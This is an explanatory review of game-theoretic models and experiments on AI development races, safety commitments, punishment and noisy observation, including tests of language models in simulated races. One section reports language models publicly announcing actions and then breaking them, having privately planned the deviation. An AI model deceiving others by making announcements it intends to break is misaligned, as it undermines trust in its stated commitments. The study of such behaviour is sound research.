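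In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled agreements in which only firms that break their word are punished. Before a race for a prize that is close, each firm can offer to play Safe throughout. The commitment is conditional, binding both firms at once and only if both offer. The journal version (2022) describes the agreement as closer to enforceable law than to soft law, because firms that break it are punished.

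Firms follow one of five strategies:

- Punishing signers offer to sign, keep the agreement and punish a partner that breaks it. They play Unsafe against a firm that won't sign.
- Non-punishing signers do the same but leave punishment to others.
- Cheaters sign and then play Unsafe.
- Open racers refuse to sign and play Unsafe.
- Safe non-signers refuse to sign but always play Safe.

Signing may slightly reduce a firm's payoff each round. A punishment reduces the offender's speed by s_β and the punisher's by s_α. In another version, an institution outside the race imposes the penalty, so signers neither punish offenders nor lose speed by doing so.

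Suppose s_β is 1 and s_α is 0.3. After the first round, a cheater is half a step ahead. Its speed then drops from 1.5 to 0.5, while the punisher's drops from 1 to 0.7. The punisher finishes after about 142 rounds, when the cheater has covered 72 of the 100 steps. The cheater earns about 1.7 per round, compared with 51 for keeping the agreement, before any cost of signing.

The simulations give the following broad results when s is 1.5:

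| Disaster risk | No rule | Punishment of all unsafe firms | Voluntary agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe, but often Safe if punishment is cheap and strong | Unsafe, by open racers |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | More often Safe, but much Unsafe play remains if punishment is costly | Mostly Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The pattern is similar when an institution punishes offenders. Cutting their speed by 0.5 instead of 1 reduces over-regulation at low risk but also reduces safety at intermediate risk.

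### What makes the agreement work

A punishing signer that meets an open racer also plays Unsafe, so neither exploits the other. At a disaster risk of 60 percent, each earns about 31, the same as two open racers, while two signers earn 51 each. Signers therefore lose nothing against open racers and gain when they meet each other, so they spread whenever mutual safety yields more than mutual racing.

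Copying a rival's behavior fails because a firm learns that its rival is unsafe only after the first round. The agreement removes this delay, since a firm that signs knows before the race starts whether the other firm has signed. Sanctions then stop firms from exploiting that knowledge by signing and breaking the agreement.

The freedom not to join lets firms race openly without a penalty when the risk is low, which is how the agreement avoids over-regulation. But this advantage depends on the model averaging payoffs over rounds. Firms that finish in two thirds of the time get 1.5 times the prize per round, as if they could immediately start another equally valuable race.

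If the prize comes only once, total earnings are a better measure. Two unsafe firms would each earn 5,133 if they avoided disaster, and two safe firms would each earn 5,100. The disaster risk above which safe firms would earn more on average would therefore be 0.6 percent instead of 33 percent. The agreement would still help, but punishing every unsafe firm would rarely be excessive, even without counting harm to anyone outside the race.

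The safe non-signer is the closest match to a developer that promises caution unconditionally before its rivals do. It earns only 0.6 per round against an open racer or a signer, both of which play Unsafe against it. In the simulations, this strategy dominates only when the disaster risk is high. At lower risks, a developer would do better to offer an agreement that takes effect when its rivals sign.

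### Weak, costly and late penalties

With no penalty, a signer facing an honest signer earns 61 by cheating but only 51 by keeping its word. The White House Accord, which has no penalties of its own, resembles this case. Its safety audits could still lead companies to put more effort into safety, but in Gan's model the Accord does not slow the race, because a company can speed up without breaking it.

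A penalty can also fail if it slows the punisher too much. If punishment reduces both firms' speed by 1, the punisher stops completely and the cheater wins after 198 rounds instead of 67. At a disaster risk of 60 percent, the cheater earns about 22, so cheating on a punisher is still a mistake. But the punisher loses about 1 per round. Punishers can therefore resist a few cheaters when they make up most of the population, but they do badly when most firms cheat. In the simulations, some cheaters survive when punishment slows the punisher this much.

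Making the penalty harsher can help even if it slows both firms equally. By the formula in Han and colleagues' punishment paper, when punishment takes 1 unit of speed from both firms, punishers are risk-dominant against unsafe firms above a disaster risk of about 60 percent. When punishment stops both firms completely, that threshold falls to 33 percent. Stopping both would be drastic for real companies, but it resembles an agreement under which any breach halts everyone's development.

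Signers who punish cheating can also be undermined by signers who leave punishment to others. While nobody cheats, both types earn the same, so copying higher earners does not preserve the willingness to punish. If non-punishers become common, cheating becomes advantageous again. Having an outside institution do the punishing avoids this problem.

All these results assume that signers detect every breach with certainty after one round. At the speeds in the example, though, detection can be fairly slow if the penalty lasts for the rest of the race. With s_β at 1 and s_α at 0.3, the punisher still wins if it starts punishing within 36 rounds, by which time the cheater is just over halfway.

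If each breach has an independent chance d of being discovered, and each discovery brings only one round of punishment, the cheater's average speed is 1.5 − d and the punisher's is 1 − 0.3d. The punisher then wins only if d is above 71 percent. If an institution imposes the penalty without slowing the honest firm, the threshold is 50 percent. At a disaster risk of 60 percent, a 25 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating on an honest signer unprofitable, but not enough for punishers to displace cheaters who are already common. When rivals can see only some of what a company does, an agreement therefore needs penalties that last well beyond the round in which someone discovers a breach.

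False accusations are another danger. If a signer could punish an honest partner with little loss to itself, the partner would stop moving and the accuser would win the whole prize, earning about 70 per round instead of 51. Han and colleagues acknowledge that firms might slow competitors for bad reasons, for example with cyberattacks, but their simulations allow only safe firms to punish, and only for unsafe conduct. A real agreement would need someone other than a competitor to judge whether a signer had broken it.

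### A population of five

The main simulations have 100 players that learn by copying each other over a very long time. Chance matters more in a smaller group, such as the frontier AI companies. With the payoffs from the first worked example and β at 0.01, a population of 100 firms, each always safe or always unsafe, is unsafe almost all the time, while a population of five is unsafe about three quarters of the time. A company can copy a competitor's pricing after a good quarter, but it can't learn from losing a race that happens only once, or from a catastrophe that destroys it. The simulations are therefore better suited to repeated contests over AI products than to a single race for the most powerful AI.

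The pattern of contact between firms also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed always-safe and always-unsafe players on networks, where each player races and copies only its neighbours. A regular grid made little difference, but unsafe conduct became much less common when a few players had many connections and most had few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. Five companies that all compete with one another have no such minority, although one company's practices may still have more influence than the others'.

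Results can also change when the programmer adds a strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* pairs an experiment on how people play a version of this race with an evolutionary model. The model includes a player that starts Unsafe and then copies its rival, a strategy that earlier models had mostly left out. With strong copying, this strategy is the most common when the maximum risk of a setback is 60 percent. Always-unsafe play is most common at 10 percent, and copiers that start Safe are most common at 90 percent. No one has similarly tested the agreement model by adding, for example, a firm that signs, behaves safely for most of the race and cheats near the end.

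*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this research, notes that the models treat development as either safe or unsafe. A real breach may be a shortened test or a generous reading of a result, which rivals would find harder to spot than a switch to Unsafe. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most models assume the winner takes everything and leave out the people who use AI. If several companies can prosper, or if customers leave a company after a scandal, current income matters more relative to the prize. The race would then be more like the distant-prize race, where monitoring and copying can both support safety without a formal agreement.

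## Experiments: do people lose the advantage of moving first when observation is noisy?

Simulated firms copy the most successful strategies, and the players in Bagwell's theory reason perfectly. Real people do neither, so economists have run experiments in which one person commits first and another gets an unreliable report of that commitment. In simple games, leaders usually learn to commit and benefit from it, even when one report in ten is wrong. Leaders do less well when players have many options, but this also happens when observation is perfect.

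### Bagwell's prediction in the laboratory

Huck and Müller ran their test in early 1998 with 142 participants, most of them economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. A leader chose Push or Share, and a follower then chose Yield or Resist. These names are only for convenience, since the students saw neutral labels. The payoffs were in German marks, with the leader's first:

| | Follower: Yield | Follower: Resist |
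| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader: Push | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader: Share | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If both players chose at the same time, the leader would earn 1.60 more from Share than from Push, whatever the follower did. The leader would therefore choose Share, the follower would resist, and the leader would get 3.20. If the follower can see the leader choose Push, the follower does better by yielding, and the leader gets 4.80. The first-mover advantage is therefore 1.60, and it comes at the follower's expense, unlike in the Safe/Fast game.

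In the sessions with noise, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower wrote a reply on the sealed envelope before opening it. Players met a new opponent in every round, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular opponent.

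Forty students played five rounds without noise, forty played with signals that were wrong 1 percent of the time, and forty played with signals that were wrong 10 percent of the time. Another 22 people played ten rounds at 10 percent. Bagwell's pure-strategy prediction for the noisy sessions is that leaders always share and followers always resist. The round-by-round counts in the 1998 working paper give these percentages:

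| Chance that a signal is wrong | Leaders who pushed, first round | Leaders who pushed, last round | Leaders who pushed, all rounds | Followers who yielded after a "push" signal | Followers who resisted after a "share" signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 70% | 77% | 90% | 96% |
| 1% | 65% | 95% | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| 10%, five rounds | 35% | 70% | 51% | 94% | 85% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 27% | 82% | 71% | 93% | 92% |

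Bagwell's prediction fits beginners reasonably well when the noise is noticeable. At 10 percent noise, only about a third of leaders pushed in the first round, compared with three quarters when followers could see perfectly. But the leaders soon learned that followers believed the signals. Across the two sessions at 10 percent, leaders averaged about 4.43 marks from Push and 3.75 from Share. By the last round, they pushed at least as often as leaders did without noise. The published article by Huck and Müller covers four versions of the game instead of three, and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

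The 95 percent in the second row does not mean that a little noise helps. Huck and Müller thought that students who could see everything understood the game after two rounds, got bored and tried something different. Only 3 of the 23 Share choices in that session came from leaders who had met resistance after pushing. The samples are also small. Each row comes from one group of 20 or 11 leaders who repeatedly met the same pool of followers, so that group's habits could have shaped the whole row.

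### Why followers believed the signals

Followers may have believed the signals because people naturally treat a report as a fact. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's explanation, that real players are never quite sure what someone else has done, also fits the data, and the followers in this experiment had good reason to be unsure.

In the ten-round session, two of the 11 leaders chose Share in almost every round. They said afterwards that it felt less risky, since a leader who shares can never get the lowest payoff of 1.60. If 18 percent of leaders share and 10 percent of signals are wrong, a "share" signal is true about two thirds of the time. A follower in this game does best to believe any signal that is more likely true than false, so followers were right to resist when they saw "share". By almost always sharing, these two leaders gave followers a reason to pay attention to the signal, which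 gave the other leaders a reason to push. The committed types in the three-type version of the Safe/Fast game had the same effect.

Van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium fits the leaders' behaviour better than the followers'. It predicts that leaders push 99 percent of the time with 1 percent noise and 90 percent of the time with 10 percent noise. In the last round, 19 of 20 leaders pushed with 1 percent noise and 9 of 11 with 10 percent noise. These figures are statistically compatible with the equilibrium, but with so few leaders, they are also compatible with many other predictions. With 10 percent noise, the equilibrium requires followers to yield after 37.5 percent of "share" signals, but they yielded after only 12 percent, which looks more like trust in the signal than careful randomising.

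Another possible explanation is that the order of moves matters by itself. If both players know who went first, they might both expect that player to get the better outcome, even if the second player sees nothing of the first move. Müller (1999), in *The quality of the signal matters*, examined this and concluded that the quality of the signal, not knowledge of the order of moves, explained the results. For AI developers, this would mean that announcing a policy first gains little unless rivals also get reasonably good information about what the developer does.

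It is unclear how long the pattern would last. Oechssler and Schlag's theory implies that at 10 percent noise, commitment should eventually disappear in any population of more than ten players who learn by imitation. Commitment was becoming more common when these sessions ended, but five or ten rounds may be too few to reveal a slow decline.

### Leaders who hold back and followers who punish

A leader with only two choices cannot commit to a little less. In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) gave players a wider choice in a market where two firms decide how much to produce. The follower either saw the leader's output exactly or saw nothing. As theory predicts, leaders gained more from moving first when followers were more likely to see the leader's choice. But the version published in 2006 describes the advantage as weaker than theory predicts.

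Followers who couldn't see the leader's output tried to guess it and chose their own output well given that guess. Followers who could see it produced slightly more than was best for them, which lowered the price for both firms. Müller and colleagues think followers regarded equal outputs as fair and punished leaders who tried to take more. Leaders then became more cautious.

The profits in a similar experiment without noise show why mild punishment is so effective. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010), a survey of these experiments, describes a market in which two firms that choose at the same time should produce 8 units each and earn 64 each. If one firm moves first, it should produce 12 units, and the follower's best reply is 6, which gives the leader 72 and the follower 36. If the follower produces 7 instead, its profit falls by only 1, to 35, while the leader's falls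 by 12, to 60. The leader then earns less than the 64 it would have earned if both firms had chosen at the same time.

Among that experiment's 134 participants, leaders mostly produced less than theory predicts and followers produced more, even though followers saw everything. According to Hildenbrand, the results of *Noisy leadership* are largely the same. The gap between theory and behaviour in these markets therefore seems to have more to do with fairness than with noise.

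A developer that commits to safety isn't trying to take more than its share, so its rivals have less reason to punish it. This is closer to a market where firms compete on price, because prices there are strategic complements, meaning that when one firm raises its price, the others gain by raising theirs. Hildenbrand describes an experiment with 120 students in which theory predicts profits of 53 each if firms choose at the same time, and 58 for the leader and 68 for the follower if one chooses first. When players' partners changed, the median prices in the last five rounds matched the prediction exactly. People therefore seem readier to follow a leader when following benefits them too, but observation in this experiment was not noisy.

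In all these experiments, the experimenter decided who went first. When players could choose whether to move early, they rarely settled into the roles of leader and follower as theory predicts. Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) report that in an earlier experiment with competition on output, only 5.4 percent of outcomes fit that prediction. In about half, both firms produced the same amount, and many others were failures to coordinate. Fonseca and colleagues then made one firm's costs lower than the other's, so that it would be the natural leader. According to Hildenbrand, the low-cost firm led in 31 percent of rounds and the high-cost firm in 18 percent, but firms that moved early made little use of their lead and produced about as much as if both had moved together.

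### When followers must pay to look

Morgan and Várdy (2004), in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, ran a laboratory test in which followers must pay to see the leader's move. When the leader has only two choices, theory preserves the advantage only in a mixed equilibrium, and Huck and Müller's payoffs can be used to calculate the fee above which that equilibrium disappears. If signals are perfect but cost the follower k marks, the leader is indifferent between Push and Share when the follower looks half the time and otherwise yields without looking. A follower who looks avoids a loss of 1.60 marks whenever the leader has shared, so it is willing to pay k if leaders share with probability k/1.60. Leaders therefore share 5 percent of the time at a fee of 0.08 marks and half the time at 0.80, where a follower who hasn't looked no longer has any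 reason to yield. Above 0.80 marks, a third of what a follower earns by yielding to a committed leader, nobody looks and the leader loses the advantage.

### Leading by example

A choice about safety resembles a public goods game more than a market game in which a leader competes with a follower. In a public goods game, players decide whether to give up something of their own for a benefit that everyone shares. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, had 192 students at the University of Nottingham play such a game in pairs, for 18 rounds with changing partners.

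In each round, a player could keep 40 pence or contribute it. Each contribution paid both players the same return, which was equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence. The leader always knew the return, and in half of the sessions the follower knew it too. In both kinds of session, some followers saw the leader's choice before making their own and others didn't.

The conflict of interest arises when the return is 30 pence. A player who contributes then loses 10 pence and gives the other player 30. If both contribute, each gets 60 pence instead of 40, but each would do better still by keeping the money while the other contributed. The players contributed at these rates:

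| What the follower knows when the return is 30 pence | Leaders who contributed | Followers who contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader's choice, but not the return | 75% | 64% |
| Neither | 15% | 29% |
| Both | 27% | 9% |
| The return, but not the leader's choice | 16% | 27% |

A visible example was very effective when only the leader knew the return. Over all rounds, followers contributed 81 percent of the time after the leader contributed and 8 percent of the time after the leader refused. That is a difference of 73 percentage points, and a leader needs a difference of at least 33 points to profit from contributing when the return is 30 pence. Total contributions were about 50 percent higher than when followers couldn't see the leader's choice. Leaders earned £11.70 on average instead of £10.10, and followers earned £12.30 instead of £10.40.

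When followers already knew the return, letting them see the leader's choice did not significantly change total contributions or earnings. Followers contributed a third of the time if the leader had, which was just enough for the leader to break even, and never if the leader hadn't. Because most leaders didn't contribute, followers' contributions fell from 27 percent when the leader's choice was hidden to 9 percent when it was visible.

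Potters and colleagues conclude that a leader's example works mainly by conveying information. A leader who gives up 40 pence shows the follower that contributing is worthwhile, because the leader would not have given up the money for a return of zero. By analogy, a developer that slows down at a loss to itself should influence its rivals most when they think it knows something about the danger that they don't. If they have seen the same evidence and still expect to gain by racing, probably only a minority of them will follow. The follower in the Safe/Fast game is easier to persuade, because matching a safe leader is already in its interest.

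In the experiment, the leader's choice conveyed only good or bad news about the return. A real developer's caution may also suggest to rivals that it is ahead, a complication from Ding's model of warnings that the analogy leaves out.

Followers in Nottingham also saw the leader's contribution without error. *Noisy signaling* (2011) uses theory and an experiment to study what happens when observation is noisy. In the theory, people must spend more to show that they are a more valuable type as noise increases, and in the laboratory they did spend more. A careful developer that rivals can barely observe may likewise need to sacrifice more to distinguish itself from a careless one.

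### How reliable is the effect of a good example?

Other experiments on whether leading by example raises contributions have had mixed results. Yu and Kocher (2020) list five studies in which it did and six in which the effect was weak or non-significant, including the one by Potters and colleagues. In almost all of them, however, followers contributed more when leaders contributed more. Eisenkopf and Koelpin (2021) point to research showing that many people are conditional cooperators, who like to match what others give. Such people match a stingy leader as readily as a generous one, so making the leader visible helps only if enough leaders set a good example.

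*Endogenous Leadership*, by Arbak and Villeval, found that groups did better with voluntary leaders, but that these leaders had no more influence than ones the experimenters had appointed. Arbak and Villeval attribute this to sorting, because the people who choose to lead differ from those who don't. If the same holds for companies, a developer that a regulator required to go first might influence the others as much as one that volunteered.

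In an experiment by Nithammer and co-authors, groups voted for a leader after reading candidates' statements. They preferred candidates who wrote explicitly about fairness and efficiency, and leaders who promised fairness were more likely to behave fairly. But once the leader had contributed, followers responded mainly to the contribution and paid less attention to what the leader had written, so promises were a poor substitute for a visible first move.

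Past behaviour can also limit what a leader achieves. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2017), in *Communication, leadership and coordination failure*, used a minimum-effort game, in which everyone's payoff depends on whoever tries least. A shared catastrophe is somewhat similar, since the least careful developer may determine the risk for all. Some groups had a leader who suggested an effort level, and others had one who moved first. Both kinds of leader could raise effort in new groups, but neither was enough in groups with a history of low effort. The game made leading hard, because the benefit of coordinating was small compared with the cost of effort. Still, the result favours committing before an industry has settled into racing.

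### From students to companies

The stakes in these experiments were low. Huck and Müller's students earned about 25 marks each, and those in Nottingham earned £11.52 for less than an hour. With so little to lose, a student can punish a greedy leader or try something new out of boredom, but a company with billions of dollars at risk probably cannot. Where concern for fairness explains the gap between behavior and theory, larger stakes might therefore narrow it, but they would not make companies any surer of what their rivals are doing.

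Players also knew every payoff. A follower in Berlin could see from the decision tree that yielding to Push paid 2.40 and resisting paid 0.80. AI companies disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much the winner of the race would gain, so one company may not know whether another would want to match its caution. A commitment could therefore fail even if everyone saw it clearly.

Players also knew how reliable the signal was, because they were told how many of the 100 chips produced a false report, and the leader could not change the odds. A rival that reads about a developer's safety tests has to estimate how often such reports are wrong, and the developer may have helped to write them. Even the noisiest of Huck and Müller's sessions in 1998 were well below 25 percent noise, the limit up to which commitment can work with their payoffs and with Bagwell's. Outsiders' information about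 a halted training run could easily be worse than that.

Perhaps the most important difference from AI development is that players in the experiment got regular feedback. At the end of every round, followers opened the envelope and learned whether the signal had been true, and leaders saw how followers had replied. Both then played again with someone new. An AI developer may make only one or two decisions of this kind, and its rivals may not learn for years whether it kept its word. Its position is closer to the first round at 10 percent noise, when about a third of leaders committed, than to the last, when about three quarters did. Companies do have advisers and time to think, which may make up for some of the missing practice.

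In the output experiment with 134 participants, pairs who stayed together competed less fiercely than those who changed partners, but when firms chose at the same time, this restraint broke down in the final rounds. Developers deal with the same few competitors year after year, so they could face the same endgame problem, as the chain store did in its last few towns.

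## Experiments: how people and language models behave in a simulated AI race

Most of the experiments on moving first used neutral labels, markets or shared funds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han asked pairs of people to play rival companies in a technology race. Players tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. But they saw all of each other's past moves and could not make binding commitments, so the experiment doesn't test whether an early commitment works, let alone one that rivals see imperfectly.

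### The race

As in the simulated races, Safe moved a player one step and Unsafe one and a half. In each round, both players chose at the same time and earned a small payoff, in units worth 2 pence each:

| | Rival: Safe | Rival: Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player: Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player: Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race ended at random after at least five rounds. Whoever was ahead won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. A setback could then wipe out everything a winner or tied player had earned in the race, but a player who finished behind faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe.

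Suppose the maximum chance of a setback is 60 percent and the race ends after five rounds. If Ana and Ben always play Safe, they tie and get 55 units each. If Ana plays Unsafe in the first round only, she finishes half a step ahead with 106.4 units. Her chance of a setback is one fifth of 60 percent, or 12 percent, so her expected payoff is 93.6 units. Ben gets 4.6.

Ben can catch up by playing Unsafe in the second round. Each player then has 56 units and a 12 percent chance of losing them, for an average of 49.3. That is far better for Ben than 4.6, but both would have done better if neither had played Unsafe.

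The same arithmetic gives a player's expected payoff for other choices in a five-round race:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Always Safe | 104.3 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 100.8 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 54.0 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
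| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player whose rival always races does better by staying half a step behind, because only the winner can suffer a setback. Finishing second would not protect the player from a catastrophe that affected everyone.

### What the planned tests found

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's risk tolerance, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often those people played Unsafe.

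The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they raced. *Humans Are More Diverse* calculates that an evolutionary model with strong copying predicts a fall in Unsafe play from 98 percent to 2 percent between those two levels. That prediction is much less accurate here than a guess of no change.

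Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent treatment after noticing that many people opened with Unsafe. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than in the other two groups. But they played months after the others, and 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and risk tolerance, the differences between risk levels are not significant.

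### What players seemed to respond to

The remaining findings are exploratory because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the planned tests had failed. They come from 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round of each race onward.

The clearest pattern is that people played Unsafe more often when their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), so a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player with a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one. The estimate applies to players who had just played Safe and were at an average position in the race.

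The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, each step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but only when both players had just played Safe. Without players' first-round choices in the regression, that result is no longer significant (p = 0.113). Players who had just played Unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again if they were ahead.

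People who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more later. Their odds of playing it later were 34 percent higher in the simplest regression, a statistically significant difference, and 24 percent higher in the fullest one, just short of significance.

Even the main pattern looks less certain in another regression from the paper's supplement, which allows for some pairs racing more than others throughout. The coefficient on the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), so part of what looks like a reaction to that move may be a lasting difference between pairs.

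*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports a different result for players who were behind in a laboratory patent race. They put in the least effort, leaders put in more, and tied players put in the most. This resembles Kocourek's model, in which news of a rival's breakthrough discourages a firm that has not had one. One reason for the difference could be that catching up in a patent race costs money. In the AI race, Unsafe paid more than Safe in every round, and choosing Unsafe put a player who was behind at risk only if they caught up.

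### Why a safe opening is not a commitment

Neither player could see the other's opening move before choosing their own. A player who opened with Safe could later switch to Unsafe without penalty. The rival might learn something about the player's character from a Safe opening, but it did not limit what the player could do next.

The link between opening moves and later choices also doesn't show that opening with Safe makes a race safer, because careful people may open with Safe and keep playing it whatever happens. An experimenter would need to assign opening moves at random to separate the effect of the move from the kind of person who makes it.

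The link between one player's move and the rival's next move has a similar problem. Suppose Ana plays Unsafe in round one, Ben retaliates in round two, and Ana plays Unsafe in round three because she had always planned to. In the regression, Ana's third move would look like a response to Ben's retaliation. For this reason, Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their estimates as causal.

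The second round is a cleaner test because players were paired at random and neither could have influenced the other's opening move. Comparing second-round moves after a rival's Safe or Unsafe opening would show how people react to what a rival has done, but not how they react to a promise about what the rival will do.

A visible, binding promise to play Safe throughout would probably have backfired in this race. If Ben had made one, Ana's best reply would have been a single Unsafe move, leaving Ben with 4.6 units in the five-round example. A promise to copy Ana's last move would have protected him better. If she had then played Unsafe early, the race would have ended in the tie worth 49.3 units, less than the 55 she could get by staying Safe. She might still have gained by playing Unsafe in the last round, but she couldn't know which round that would be.

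### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the two-player race, with each model playing against itself. The models differed greatly in how often they played Unsafe. Statistical models were used to predict each player's next move from five facts, including the level of risk, who was ahead and the rival's last move. The right-hand column below shows the share of the predictive weight that fell on the rival's last move.

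| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight on the rival's last move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost as often as people did, but the rival's last move poorly predicted its choices. A rival's visible restraint might therefore influence people but have little effect on this model, a difference that can't be seen from the averages alone.

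The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading in another way. The model played Unsafe on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its opponent, the same model, did the same. The opponent's last move therefore mostly indicated the level of risk, so the model may not have been reciprocating at all.

People also varied more among themselves. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence followed one of the same two.

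A model can choose a valid move without understanding the race, so the researchers also tested comprehension. They ran their detailed test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that is not among the seven in the table. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules and every question about the payoff from a single round, but only 37 percent of questions that required working out the current state of the race and 17 percent of those that required calculating an expected payoff. These scores don't show how well the seven models in the table understood the race, and they are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

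Instructions affected the models much more than risk tolerance affected people. In tests with six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks, models played Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often with the most risk-tolerant description than with the most cautious one. Results from a simulated race may therefore depend as much on how an experimenter describes the players as on the incentives.

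Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano played it between 83 and 87 percent of the time at every group size. The results can't show whether more competitors make a race less safe, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

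### Promises and secrecy in other simulations

Two other studies include some features that these races lack. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five language models played a game of ten rounds. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, the players took turns publicly announcing what they would do, and then they chose their actions. The announcements were free and not binding.

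Whether the models kept their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 always kept its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, but broke it 62 percent of the time in a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. GPT-5.2 broke its word 15 percent of the time in the first game, but 97 percent in a game where diners split a bill and are each tempted to order something expensive. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had nearly always set out the deviation in their private plans beforehand.

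Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt the other players. Llama 4 Maverick usually announced that it would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. When Shi and colleagues mixed different models, some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting gaps in payoffs lasted all ten rounds.

These results suggest that an announcement alone may be reliable when whoever makes it has little to gain by breaking it, and of little use otherwise. They don't show how well announcements work when outsiders can't check them, because players learned everyone's actions after each round.

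Secrecy is central to Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Teams could keep their research secret, and some publicly signed agreements, then broke them in private.

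A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered teams the option to delay the most advanced AI, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to take it.

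This is the nearest thing to a test of promises in an AI race with hidden moves, but it is weak evidence about how often real companies would cheat. The findings rest on the reflections of three facilitators who had helped design the game and who completed a standard written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Asking players privately whether they want to cheat may also give them the idea. Most importantly, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had no comparison group that played with open research or binding promises, so they couldn't measure the effect of either.

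### The missing experiment

No published AI-race experiment appears to have varied both how clearly rivals see a promise and whether its maker can break it. The Safe/Fast game could provide the payoffs for one. Each player would choose a speed once per race, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. A head start would make racing alone more valuable to the leader than to the follower:

| Choices | Chance of disaster | Prizes without a disaster (leader, follower) | Average payoffs (leader, follower) |
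| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both Safe | 0% | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only the leader Fast | 50% | 12, 2 | 6, 1 |
| Only the follower Fast | 50% | 2, 8 | 1, 4 |
| Both Fast | 60% | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

The average payoffs match those of the original game, so theory already makes predictions for different kinds of promise:

| What the leader can do | What the follower sees before choosing | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
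| Announce a speed, then change it freely | The announcement | Both Fast |
| Lock in a speed | The leader's speed | Both Safe |
| Lock in a speed | A report that is wrong 20% of the time | Leader Safe 80% of the time, or mostly or always Fast |
| Lock in a speed | A report that is wrong 40% of the time | Both Fast |
| Lock in a speed | Nothing | Both Fast |

Researchers would assign pairs to these conditions at random. Comparing the first two rows would show the effect of preventing the leader from reversing its choice, and comparing the second and last rows would show the effect of letting the follower see that choice. The 20 percent condition is the most informative about partial observability, because theory allows several outcomes there and only an experiment can show which one people reach.

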